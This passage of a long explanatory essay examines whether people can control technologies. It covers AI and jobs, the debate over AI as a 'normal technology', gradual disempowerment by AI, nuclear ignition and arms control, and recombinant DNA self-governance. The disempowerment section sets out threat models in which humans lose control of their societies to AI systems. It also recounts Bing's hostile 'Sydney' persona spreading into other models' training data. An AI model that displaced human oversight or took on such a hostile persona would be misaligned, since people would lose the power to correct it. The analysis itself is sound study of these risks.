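Joshua Fairfield, a law professor at Washington and Lee University, disputes the claim that law cannot keep up with technology, calling it "propaganda" that technology companies spread to avoid responsibility for harm. In *Runaway Technology*, he describes law as a social technology that people use to agree on how to live with new tools. Spears and swords made killing easier, so people developed rules about when killing was a crime. Courts and legislatures often wait for years on purpose, because a rule made too early may be a bad one. He adds that many countries regulate technologies that Americans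 say cannot be regulated.

Fairfield is right that the claim often disguises a choice. Parliament had time to regulate stocking frames in 1812 and declined to. But the ability to make new law is only part of control. Fairfield warns that the gap will widen unless legal change speeds up, and he cites state surveillance as a case where the law does little to restrain governments even when citizens broadly agree that it should. Those citizens have a goal they cannot reach. Legislators can also lose control when a technology changes faster than they can write rules for it. A rule that takes ten years to write can still be useful if the technology changes fundamentally every thirty years, but if it changes every two, the rule will be out of date before it is finished.

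### Young workers in 2026

The debate about AI and jobs has so far resembled that of 1966, with little sign of lost work overall and considerable argument about who is losing out. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) examined the payroll records of millions of US workers up to June 2026 and found no economy-wide displacement. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of young people in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap among the young had widened steadily since the researchers first reported it in August 2025.

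The 19% is a difference between two groups, not a fall in employment. If employment in the less exposed occupations had grown by 10%, for example, that gap would mean employment in the exposed ones had shrunk by about 11%.

Whether AI caused the gap is still in dispute. Critics of the study's first version, including economists at Google, blamed higher interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research reports that other researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the US and the UK, starting in 2022. Interest rates began to rise that same year, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of it, so the timing does not settle the cause. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes the whole field as in its "first inning".

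Even if AI explains all of the American gap, this is still the kind of displacement the 1966 commission described, in which particular people lose opportunities while total employment holds up. Governments can respond with training, wage subsidies or support for first jobs, but they may not always be able to.

### The case that slow adoption keeps people in charge

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" that AI, like electricity and the internet, may transform society and still remain a tool that people control. They reject the idea that AI will decide its own future.

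Their argument depends on the steps between a laboratory result and a change in how people live. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* lists four: researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people and firms start using the products, and organizations, laws and habits change to take advantage of them. Each step takes time and provides lessons for the earlier ones. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan compares this process with the electrification of factories, which took decades. Owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they had also rearranged their buildings and retrained their workers.

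The essay also distinguishes having a technology from relying on it. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor think most of the benefit and harm comes when people use a system, so they see many points at which employers, professions and regulators can intervene. They expect supervising AI to become a growing share of human work. They want governments to make society more resilient to failures. They oppose drastic restrictions based on fears of superintelligence because they think such restrictions would do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology. A reviewer in Jotwell, a journal about new legal scholarship, points out that this is no argument against laws on present harms such as deepfakes or lost jobs.

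*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply posted in 2026, accepts much of the point about speed but argues that slow adoption is a fact about institutions, and that a gradual change can still be unlike any earlier one. In its view, AI offers a substitute for human judgment, which electricity never did. The reply also disputes the adoption figures, because a survey of adults misses AI used inside company software. In programming, at least, adoption has been very fast. According to the reply, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code wrote about 90% of its own code.

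A sharper disagreement concerns supervision, since a supervisor who cannot improve on a system's work, or tell when it is wrong, has little control over it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with people who use AI, and see no useful sense in which AI alone is more intelligent. The reply cites chess. After the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, Kasparov promoted teams of one human and one computer, which for years played better than computers alone. By about 2013 the human no longer added anything. Narayanan and Kapoor treat chess as a special case in which speed matters most, and believe that in many other fields people already perform close to the limit of what anyone could achieve. That belief has fared badly in mathematics, where an OpenAI model in 2026 disproved a central conjecture in geometry that people had failed to settle for 80 years.

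The evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor on one important point. Organizations outside the software industry change slowly, which gives governments time, though this helps only if people still have the power to act at the end of it. AI that helps build better AI could shorten that time, because a laboratory can use it without waiting for anyone else to adopt it.

### How people could lose control without a rebellion

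*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could slowly and permanently lose the ability to steer their societies as AI improves step by step, even if no machine turns on its makers.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do. It is partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, choosing what to buy or going on strike. But these systems also need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so whoever is in charge has to keep a large part of the population fed, educated and more or less willing to cooperate. This pressure is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. They expect it to weaken as AI becomes cheaper or better than people in one role after another.

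In the economy, companies make what people want, such as coffee, because people have wages to spend. Labour has received about 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI did most of the work, wages would no longer be households' main source of income, and unless governments replaced them, companies would have less reason to make what households want. More of the economy would serve other customers, such as companies building computing centres for AI. A firm that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose business to firms that did not. People would also stop training for work they expected machines to take over, which would make the machines harder to do without. The falling employment of young Americans in jobs exposed to AI may be an early case of this, if AI is the cause, because firms train experienced workers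 by first hiring beginners.

People could grow richer even as their share of economic decisions shrinks towards zero. In a harsher outcome, AI businesses could bid up the price of land, energy and raw materials until many people cannot afford necessities.

Culture has also depended on people, because ideas and customs spread from person to person, so a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. Once AI systems write, select and increasingly read much of what circulates, a belief could spread without benefiting any human. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on an unstable, hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of other companies' models, some of which would imitate Sydney after a few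 lines of prompting. This is thin evidence for a loss of control, though, because Sydney spread through people's fascination with it, and companies now routinely adjust their models to suppress it.

The argument about the state draws on more history. Kulveit and colleagues follow the sociologist Charles Tilly, who held that rulers gave people rights and services largely because they needed those people's taxes and military service. Political scientists have also studied "rentier states", which get most of their income from oil or similar sources and can be less responsive to their citizens. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would be in a similar position. It might also need fewer police officers and soldiers, who have sometimes refused to fire on crowds, and it could use AI to detect protests before they began.

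The comparison with rentier states works only in part. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a government can answer to its citizens without depending on their taxes. But Norway still needs Norwegians to run its schools, courts and army, and no existing state shows what happens when a government needs its people for almost nothing.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these systems to repair another would only move the problem. For instance, the government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, much as the 1964 committee proposed. But citizens who once supported the government through their taxes would then depend on it for their living, just as the government lost its practical reasons to listen to them.

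In 1964 the American government could correct its course, and citizens could vote out a government that failed to do so. Kulveit and colleagues describe a society losing these means of correction, which turns the worry about adjustment into a worry about control. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), Chin, Chiodo and colleagues treat this as close to what they mean by losing control, although no machine has to gain control. They say that anyone in control must be able to set and revise goals, notice what is happening and act on it, have enough power to deal with obstacles, and keep the parts of a system working towards the same ends. Citizens in a gradually disempowered society could still want things and see that they were not getting them, but they would lack the power to do anything about it, even though each company and ministry might be achieving its own goals.

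### Whether ownership, votes, law or loyal AI would prevent it

The most common objection is that people would own the machines. Wages might vanish, but shareholders would collect the profits, and governments could give every citizen a share. Kulveit and colleagues agree that people might stay wealthy this way, but doubt that ownership would preserve people's influence. They point to the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with most of the country's wealth and lost power to entrepreneurs. Owners might also be unable to follow what their AI managers were doing, and the value of their property would depend on the state's willingness to protect it.

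The aristocrats are a weaker precedent than they seem, because they lost their position to other people. Humanity would lose out in the same way only if wealth built up in companies that no human could direct. Governments can make that harder by restricting what AI systems may own, which Kulveit and colleagues recommend, though they admit that a country with strict limits might fall behind one without them.

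Kulveit and colleagues expect even voting, which looks like a stronger safeguard, to give people less control. Elections would continue, but politicians would rely on AI to draft laws, predict their effects and even explain existing law, and voters could not fall back on strikes or mass protests if a government ignored the result. Retired people do keep political influence without working, and in most democracies they receive generous pensions because they vote. But they live among workers who expect to be old one day, and other people's work keeps the state running, so their example does not show that an entire population could do the same.

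Constitutions and courts protect even people with no economic power, which is another reason to doubt the argument, but that protection depends on people to write, interpret and carry out the laws. An official or judge who finds an order outrageous can refuse it. If AI took over most of this work, the law might become too complicated for anyone to use without a machine's help. Fairfield's defence of law has the same weakness. He thinks law can keep up because people are good at working out new rules together, which gives little reassurance about a legal system in which people no longer do so.

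The hardest objection to answer is that if everyone had an AI assistant that faithfully did what they wanted, it could warn them that they were losing influence and help them resist. Kulveit and colleagues reply that obedience to each user does not guarantee a good result for all of them. A company's loyal assistant will advise it to replace its staff if its competitors are doing so. The advice is sound for each firm, but when all of them follow it, they weaken the customers and citizens they depend on. Arms races and overfishing work the same way, and better advice to each participant does not prevent them.

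But fishing countries have sometimes agreed on quotas, and good advisers might make such agreements easier by predicting the damage and checking that everyone complied. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI delegates that would represent people's interests, along with better tools for forecasting and bargaining. The dispute is therefore about whether AI would help people to cooperate faster than it gave them reasons to compete. Nobody has evidence on this yet, and Kulveit and colleagues concede that no one has a convincing plan.

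*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose their influence. That is a large assumption, because millions of people who had lost their incomes but could still vote, and still staffed the army and the power stations, might well stop the process halfway. Whether they did would depend on how much of their loss of influence they noticed while they could still act, and rising prosperity might hide much of this loss.

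For this reason Kulveit and colleagues want governments to measure human influence directly. They suggest tracking AI's share of national income separately from those of labour and capital, the proportion of major company decisions that AI systems make, and how complex legislation has become. None of these is yet a standard statistic. Employment is, and the figures for mid-2026 show that the American economy still depended heavily on human workers.

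## Nuclear weapons and the pressure of competition

The history of nuclear weapons offers some evidence on whether rivals can agree to hold back, since governments have been trying to do so for 80 years. These weapons have also raised two different fears of losing control. During the Second World War, physicists asked whether a single bomb could set the whole atmosphere burning, and they calculated an answer. The other fear, which no calculation could settle, was that states would go on building bigger bombs even though many of the people who made them wanted to stop.

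### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

A fission bomb depends on a runaway process, one whose output speeds it up. A neutron splits a uranium or plutonium nucleus, which releases more neutrons, which split more nuclei. The reaction ends after about a millionth of a second, when the core blows apart. At a 1942 meeting in Berkeley, California, the physicist Edward Teller asked whether the bomb's heat could start a second runaway process with far more fuel.

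He was thinking of fusion, in which light nuclei join or rearrange and release energy. Nuclei repel each other, so they fuse only when they collide very fast, which happens at extreme temperatures. Air is mostly nitrogen. If a bomb heated the surrounding air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, the energy released might make the next layer of air fuse too, and so on until the reaction had spread around the world.

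Hans Bethe, who headed the theory division at the Los Alamos laboratory, estimated that the chance of a nuclear explosion igniting the atmosphere was very low. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) explains that he could not rule it out because nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. The physicist Arthur Compton later recalled that he would have stopped the project if the chance had been above three in a million, though there are reasons to doubt his account. By the time of the first test, in July 1945, the scientists were joking about the idea. But James Conant, one of the project's leaders, thought for a moment that the atmosphere had ignited when the flash lasted much longer than he expected.

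Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a classified report in August 1946, a year after the test. They reasoned that the reaction could spread only if hot air gained energy from fusion faster than it lost energy. The gain per second for each nitrogen nucleus is

gain = ½ × n × ⟨σv⟩ × Q.

Here n is the number of nitrogen nuclei per unit volume and Q is the energy that one fusion releases. The term ⟨σv⟩ is the average, over all collisions, of the nuclei's relative speed v multiplied by the cross section σ, which is the effective target size one nucleus presents to another. The factor of one half is there because each fusion involves two nuclei.

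Where they did not know a number, they chose one that exaggerated the danger. They set Q at 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the yield of the most energetic reaction they thought likely to be common. They set σ at 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres), about the full target area of the nuclei, as if every collision strong enough to overcome the repulsion led to fusion.

The main energy loss comes from electrons. Fast nuclei heat them, and hot electrons give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to X-rays, so this energy escapes. The three physicists called the ratio of loss to gain the "safety factor". The reaction dies out if this factor is above 1. It was in the thousands at lower temperatures but fell to a minimum of about 1.6 at around 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees.

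A factor of 1.6 is a small margin: if σ had been 3.2 barns instead of 2, gain and loss would have been equal. But no bomb could heat enough air to that temperature. The particles that carry most of the fusion energy travel about 57 metres through air before they stop, so they would escape from a smaller fireball. Heating a sphere of that radius to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of roughly 1,500 tonnes of bomb material if all the energy went into the air, but at most about 1% of the energy would. The first test bomb split about one kilogram, so it fell short by a factor of around 100 million. In a fireball that large, X-rays would also pick up energy from the electrons on their way out, which would cool the air even faster.

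Konopinski, Marvin and Teller left open a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way. They warned that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might contaminate the whole world, and they wanted more work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the missing cross sections. According to Wiescher and Langanke, nobody directly told Alexander Zucker, one of the physicists who made the measurements, why they were wanted. Nitrogen fused less readily than the report had assumed. Its cross section probably never exceeds 1 barn, which at least doubles the safety factor. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore laboratory calculated that igniting the oceans would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and 20 times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as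 the oceans contain.

The fear that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere was useful because it concerned a particular reaction, and physicists could work out what that reaction needed. They went ahead with the test before anyone had measured the reaction's cross-section, σ. That was defensible only because the available energy fell so far short of what ignition required that an error in σ hardly mattered. In October 1945 Teller wrote to his colleague Enrico Fermi that a much larger bomb would not ignite the atmosphere either, and that its danger "does not lie in physical nature but in human behavior".

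### From the German bomb to the hydrogen bomb

The American project began as a race against Germany. Chemists in Berlin discovered fission in December 1938, and in August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted with the refugee physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb. The United States began full-scale work on a bomb in 1942. That year the German army decided that a bomb would come too late for the war and stopped seriously pursuing one, but the Americans did not know this. Late in 1944, Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from having a weapon.

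The project did not slow down after the reason for starting it had gone. The physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned, but almost everyone else stayed. The war against Japan continued, the government had spent nearly $2 billion, and officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. The United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, three months after Germany surrendered.

In 1946 the American government proposed putting all dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. It wanted inspections in place before it gave up its bombs, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

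American officials then had to decide whether to develop the hydrogen bomb, which uses a fission bomb to set off fusion and can be a thousand times more powerful than a fission bomb alone. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos during the war, chaired the government's scientific advisory committee on nuclear energy. In October 1949 all eight members present opposed a crash programme. Fermi and another physicist, Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light" and suggested inviting other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They thought the United States could probably detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge, and had enough ordinary atomic bombs to respond.

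President Harry Truman decided otherwise on 31 January 1950, after a meeting that lasted only minutes. By most accounts he asked whether the Russians could build the bomb and, when his advisers said yes, replied that he had no choice. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952. In 1953 the Soviet Union tested a weapon that drew part of its energy from fusion, and in 1955 it tested a full hydrogen bomb. The American stockpile grew from about 300 warheads in 1950 to more than 18,000 in 1960.

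Truman did have a choice, but he may have been right about what would have happened if he had refused to pursue the hydrogen bomb. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a weakness and gone ahead. Fermi and Rabi's proposal relied on detecting a test, not on Stalin's goodwill, but nobody found out whether it would have worked.

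### How competition narrows the choices

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic, or shapes society more than society shapes it. The political theorist Langdon Winner used the label "autonomous technology" for all claims that technology is beyond human control. Historians who study particular inventions usually object that they find only people making decisions. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, tries to explain in an interview with Rob Wiblin (*Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable*) how both sides could be right.

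His explanation starts from the fact that a new technology gives people an option without forcing anyone to take it. Because societies differ, one of them eventually adopts it. If the technology brings a military or economic advantage, the societies that declined it lose wealth, influence or even their independence unless they adopt it too. Over time, most of the societies that still matter are ones that adopted it. The result looks like a steady trend over centuries, even though the people at any single meeting could have decided differently.

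Even if each state is unlikely to build a weapon, the chance that at least one does can be high. Suppose that ten states can each build it, and that each is 90% likely to decide against it. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten decline is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, which leaves a 65% chance that at least one builds it. These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out the pressure on the other states to reconsider once a neighbour is armed.

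The interview's introduction gives the example of Japan, whose rulers had deliberately limited its technology for centuries. In 1853 the American naval officer Matthew Perry arrived with steam-powered warships and forced the country to open to trade. Within 15 years Japan had a new government and was importing Western technology as fast as it could.

Dafoe adds that such a system can resist attempts to change its course, sometimes with equal force. The development of the hydrogen bomb was probably an example. If the United States had followed the advice of Oppenheimer's committee in 1949, a Soviet test a few years later would very likely have reversed that decision. The committee could have delayed the bomb, and perhaps changed the size of the arsenals, more easily than it could have prevented the bomb from being built.

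The theory also has two weak points in the nuclear case. First, the pressure came from what governments believed about their rivals, and in the first race those beliefs were wrong. The Americans spent most of the war competing with a German project that barely existed. Second, the theory can be made to fit any outcome, because one can say that every state that built a bomb was under enough pressure and every state that didn't was under too little. Testing the theory requires measuring the pressure separately from the decision, for example by whether a state had a nuclear-armed rival. Most of the nine nuclear states did have one when they built their weapons. The Soviet Union faced the United States, China faced both, India faced China and Pakistan faced India. But Japan, South Korea and West Germany also faced nuclear-armed rivals, and they did not build bombs.

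The historian Thomas Hughes used the term "technological momentum" for another reason technologies become hard to steer. While a technology is young, people can decide fairly freely how to develop and use it. As it matures, it acquires factories, trained staff, budgets, regulations and customers, which make it harder to change course. Collingridge's dilemma of control is similar but puts more emphasis on how little people know about a technology at the start. Hughes's idea explains what happened in 1945 better than Dafoe's theory does. By then the Manhattan Project had lost its German competitor, but it had three large sites, more than 100,000 workers and a bomb that was nearly ready.

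Rivalry and momentum usually act together, but the end of the Cold War partly separated them. The world's arsenals shrank as the rivalry faded, from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000 now, which suggests that rivalry had helped keep them large. Momentum seems to have mattered too, because the United States and Russia kept their weapons laboratories and their land-based missiles, submarines and bombers. Dafoe thinks claims that early choices lock in technologies are often exaggerated, and in this case rivalry seems to have had the larger effect on the number of warheads.

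### Why there are nine nuclear states and not twenty-five

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be 10 by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. He added that a president in the 1970s might have to face as many as 25 nuclear-armed countries. There are now nine: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel.

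Kennedy was arguing for a test ban, and his numbers were a warning of what would happen without one. That August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Underground tests remained legal, so the treaty reduced fallout without stopping weapons development. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five recognized nuclear states would negotiate towards disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. A 1996 treaty banning all nuclear explosions has never come into force, because several of the countries that must ratify it have not done so. Even so, only North Korea has openly tested a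 weapon this century.

Part of this restraint would have happened anyway, since many countries never wanted a bomb. But others started work on one and then stopped. Sweden gave up a serious programme in the 1960s. The United States pressed Taiwan and South Korea into ending theirs by threatening to withdraw support. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990, as the fighting on its borders ended and its government prepared to give up white rule.

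Physics made control much easier because a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to obtain. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that bombs use. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out the inspections, counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as enough for one weapon. Getting that much takes at least 3.5 tonnes of natural uranium and a large plant to separate it. Plutonium requires a reactor and a chemical works. Inspectors can count such sites and measure what goes in and comes out. The treaty controls the material, not the principle of the bomb, which anyone can learn from a textbook.

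Tests were also hard to hide. An American aircraft picked up radioactive dust from the first Soviet explosion within days, and seismometers can detect most underground tests. A government that obeyed a test ban therefore had a good chance of learning whether its rivals did too.

The small number of countries involved helped too. For decades two governments owned almost all the warheads, so an agreement between them covered most of the problem. Both also had an interest in stopping other countries from getting the bomb. The United States promised to defend Japan, West Germany and South Korea, with nuclear weapons if necessary. Countries still competed, but these allies had less to gain from building their own bombs because the promise already gave them much of the same protection.

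Restraint slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, moved tests underground and later reduced the arsenals. But it did not stop major powers that badly wanted the bomb from getting it, and none of the five recognized nuclear states has given up its weapons.

### Arms control in 2026

Even this restraint is now weakening. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated that the world had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles for potential use, roughly 130 more than a year before, according to Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026). The total has fallen nearly every year since the Cold War because Russia and the United States were dismantling old warheads faster than countries deployed new ones. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) predicts that this trend will soon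 reverse. China, with about 620 warheads, is expanding its arsenal fastest, and France has announced an increase in its own. In May, the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to agree on an outcome for the third review conference in a row.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Russia says it offered to observe the warhead limit for another year and Washington never replied, the Vietnamese newspaper Tuổi Trẻ reports in *Nga cảnh báo thế giới bước vào thời kỳ nguy hiểm*.

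On 19 November the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They repeated Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's 1985 statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that they set no limits on weapons and no steps towards any. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* points out that the 1985 statement was no more concrete, but helped lead to a 1987 treaty that abolished a class of missiles and a 1991 treaty that cut strategic weapons. Reagan and Gorbachev, though, led two countries with arsenals of similar size. China has long said that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before it accepts limits. Donald Trump told Fox News that the Chinese responded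 to his requests by asking whether he would give up 2,000 weapons.

In Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, Trump explains his difficulty in terms that Hughes would have recognized: "Once you have the nuclear weapons, it's very hard not to have them." Two of the conditions that once helped have also weakened. A bargain now needs three governments instead of two. American officials also allege that China has resumed nuclear testing, and they have raised this with Chinese officials this year. If small tests can stay in dispute for months, a test ban offers less reassurance than it did. The material for nuclear weapons is as hard to make as ever, which may be why the number of nuclear states has held steady even though the limits on their arsenals have weakened.

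### Is the future of technology already written?

In *The future of AI is already written* (October 2025), three founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all jobs, use the example of nuclear weapons to argue that people cannot choose which technologies to develop. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers may delay but cannot stop from reaching the bottom. They conclude that AI able to replace human workers is inevitable, and that the only real choice is whether to hasten it or let others build it.

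Their evidence is that inventions tend to appear as soon as they become possible, often in several places at once. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly the same telephone on the same day. The Aztecs and the Spanish, after more than 10,000 years apart, both had irrigation, street grids, tax officials and professional armies.

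They accept that some technologies have been held back, but say that these had good substitutes or offered no quick advantage. Countries could restrict nuclear power because they could burn coal and gas instead, and human cloning would take decades to give anyone an edge. They therefore see nuclear weapons, which have no substitute, as the true test. They think humanity failed it, because many countries built and stockpiled the weapons despite international efforts to stop them.

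The Cosmos Institute, which funds work on AI and human flourishing, published Luke Drago's point-by-point reply, *Technocalvinism*. Drago, whose own company builds AI meant to keep people competitive with machines, argues that societies often leave useful inventions unused. For example, the Aztecs put wheels on toys but not on carts. He also objects that Barnett and colleagues make their claim impossible to disprove, because they can say that any technology people declined lacked a decisive advantage. And he finds it odd that a company should recruit engineers to bring about something it considers inevitable.

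Drago argues that people can change the order in which technologies arrive. Governments subsidized solar and wind power for years before either could compete with coal, and the Apollo programme reached the Moon long before any market would have paid for it. He wants a similar effort to develop AI that helps people with their work instead of replacing them.

These examples do not answer the point about weapons, because they show governments speeding up technologies they wanted, which is easier than persuading rivals to do without one they fear. Drago could have made a better case from the nuclear record. Barnett and colleagues write that "many countries" developed nuclear weapons, but only nine of nearly 200 have them, and the number of warheads has fallen by more than 80% from its peak. If states always took an overwhelming military advantage when they could, Japan and Germany would have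 had bombs decades ago. Instead they accepted a promise of American protection, which was a partial substitute for a weapon that nothing else could match.

The early history of nuclear weapons fits Barnett and colleagues' argument much better. Within about five years of the discovery of fission, Germany, Britain, the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union had all started work on a bomb, and it is hard to imagine the twentieth century ending without one. The timing was less fixed, since the first Soviet bomb copied an American design passed on by spies and would probably have come later if the Americans had started later.

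They also concede that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use, even if they cannot forgo it. That is a large concession, because delay and regulation are most of what arms control has achieved, and a world with 25 nuclear states would be far more dangerous than one with nine. The concession also undercuts their advice. Even if somebody was bound to build hydrogen bombs, it did not follow in 1950 that building them sooner was harmless or that their builders had no responsibility for the result.

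Jan Kulveit, whose work on gradual disempowerment also depends on whether people can cooperate, makes a different objection. Kulveit argues in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* that humanity's ability to act together can change, and that a civilization better at it could choose its path through the possible technologies. The nuclear powers got better at it between 1963 and 1991, while they were still rivals, moving from a ban on some tests to deep cuts in their arsenals. They have since let much of that ability lapse.

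## Technologies that copy themselves: engineered DNA, nanomachines and mirror bacteria

Something that copies itself can continue for as long as it has energy and materials, and it may find more of both as it spreads. The chain reaction in a nuclear bomb, by contrast, soon stops because it blows its own fuel apart. Since the 1970s, the prospect of uncontrolled copying has worried researchers in genetic engineering, nanotechnology and mirror biology. Some of the people who asked for limits were developing the technology themselves, so these fields are good tests of whether researchers can halt their own work before it goes wrong.

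### Thirty-six doublings

Self-copying is the simplest kind of runaway process, because each copy can make more copies. The engineer Eric Drexler gave the best-known example in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, which Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle quote in their survey *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. Drexler imagined a machine of about a billion atoms, much smaller than a bacterium, floating in a bottle of chemicals. It adds a million atoms a second to the copy it is building, so each copy takes 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes.

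If only the first machine made copies, there would be 36 new ones after ten hours. But the copies make copies too, so the number doubles every 1,000 seconds. After t seconds there are

N = 2^(t/1,000)

machines. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, which gives 2³⁶, or about 69 billion. Together they would weigh little more than a milligram. At the same rate, they would weigh a tonne after about 18 hours and as much as the Earth after about 38.

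Some bacteria divide almost as quickly in good conditions, but they never get close to such numbers, usually because they run out of materials. Bacteria in a flask of broth stop at a few billion per millilitre, and Drexler's machines would stop once they had used up the chemicals in the bottle. Energy is another limit, because copying gives off heat. Freitas estimated in 2000 that nanomachines that fed on living things would take about 20 months to consume them all if they worked slowly enough to warm the planet by only 4°C. Faster machines would give off more heat, so people would notice them sooner.

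Errors also slow copying down. If Drexler's machine misplaced one atom in every hundred million, the average copy would have ten flaws, and only about one copy in 22,000 would have none. Most flaws would do harm or nothing, but a few might make a copy spread faster, and those copies would soon outnumber the rest. Finally, other organisms eat or infect whatever is multiplying. Viruses kill something like a fifth of the ocean's bacteria every day. A population therefore grows at

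growth rate = rate of copying − rate of loss,

and in nature the two rates are nearly equal most of the time. When a species escapes its predators and diseases, the second rate falls and the population can explode. A settler released about two dozen rabbits in south-eastern Australia in 1859, and by the 1920s the country had hundreds of millions of them at least. Food did eventually limit the rabbits, but only after they had stripped much of the land.

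### The pause of 1974

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a monkey virus into the bacterium *E. coli*. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Other biologists asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and multiplied inside people, and Berg postponed the experiment.

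By 1974 new methods had made such experiments much easier. Berg and other leading scientists met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April and wrote an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published in the journal Science in July. According to Time's *Doomsday*, they asked researchers everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment: those with animal tumour viruses, and those that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* recounts that many scientists protested, but all of them observed the pause. In 1939, by contrast, a few physicists had asked their colleagues not to publish results on nuclear fission that Germany might use, and a team in Paris published anyway.

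In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how the work could resume. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended matching the precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. Physical containment ranged from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories with airlocks. Biological containment meant using bacteria that could not live outside the laboratory. Soon afterwards the microbiologist Roy Curtiss developed a strain of *E. coli* that needed a nutrient the human gut does not supply and that died when exposed to bile. If such a bacterium escaped, it would almost stop copying itself. The scientists agreed to postpone a few experiments, such as those with genes from the most dangerous disease organisms.

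The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much American medical research, turned these principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines bound laboratories with federal funding but not private companies. From 1979 the NIH relaxed them in stages, and within a few years most experiments needed only ordinary precautions. Tests had been reassuring. In one, *E. coli* carrying the genes of a mouse tumour virus was far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. Money was also at stake, since scientists had used engineered bacteria to make human insulin by 1978.

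In the Asilomar episode, scientists paused some experiments, learned more and adjusted the rules as the evidence came in. Biologists often cite this as proof that scientists can govern themselves. But the pause lasted only seven months and covered few experiments, and the danger proved much smaller than many had feared, so the episode is weak evidence of what a field would do if it had to give up something valuable for good.

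### Who was not at Asilomar

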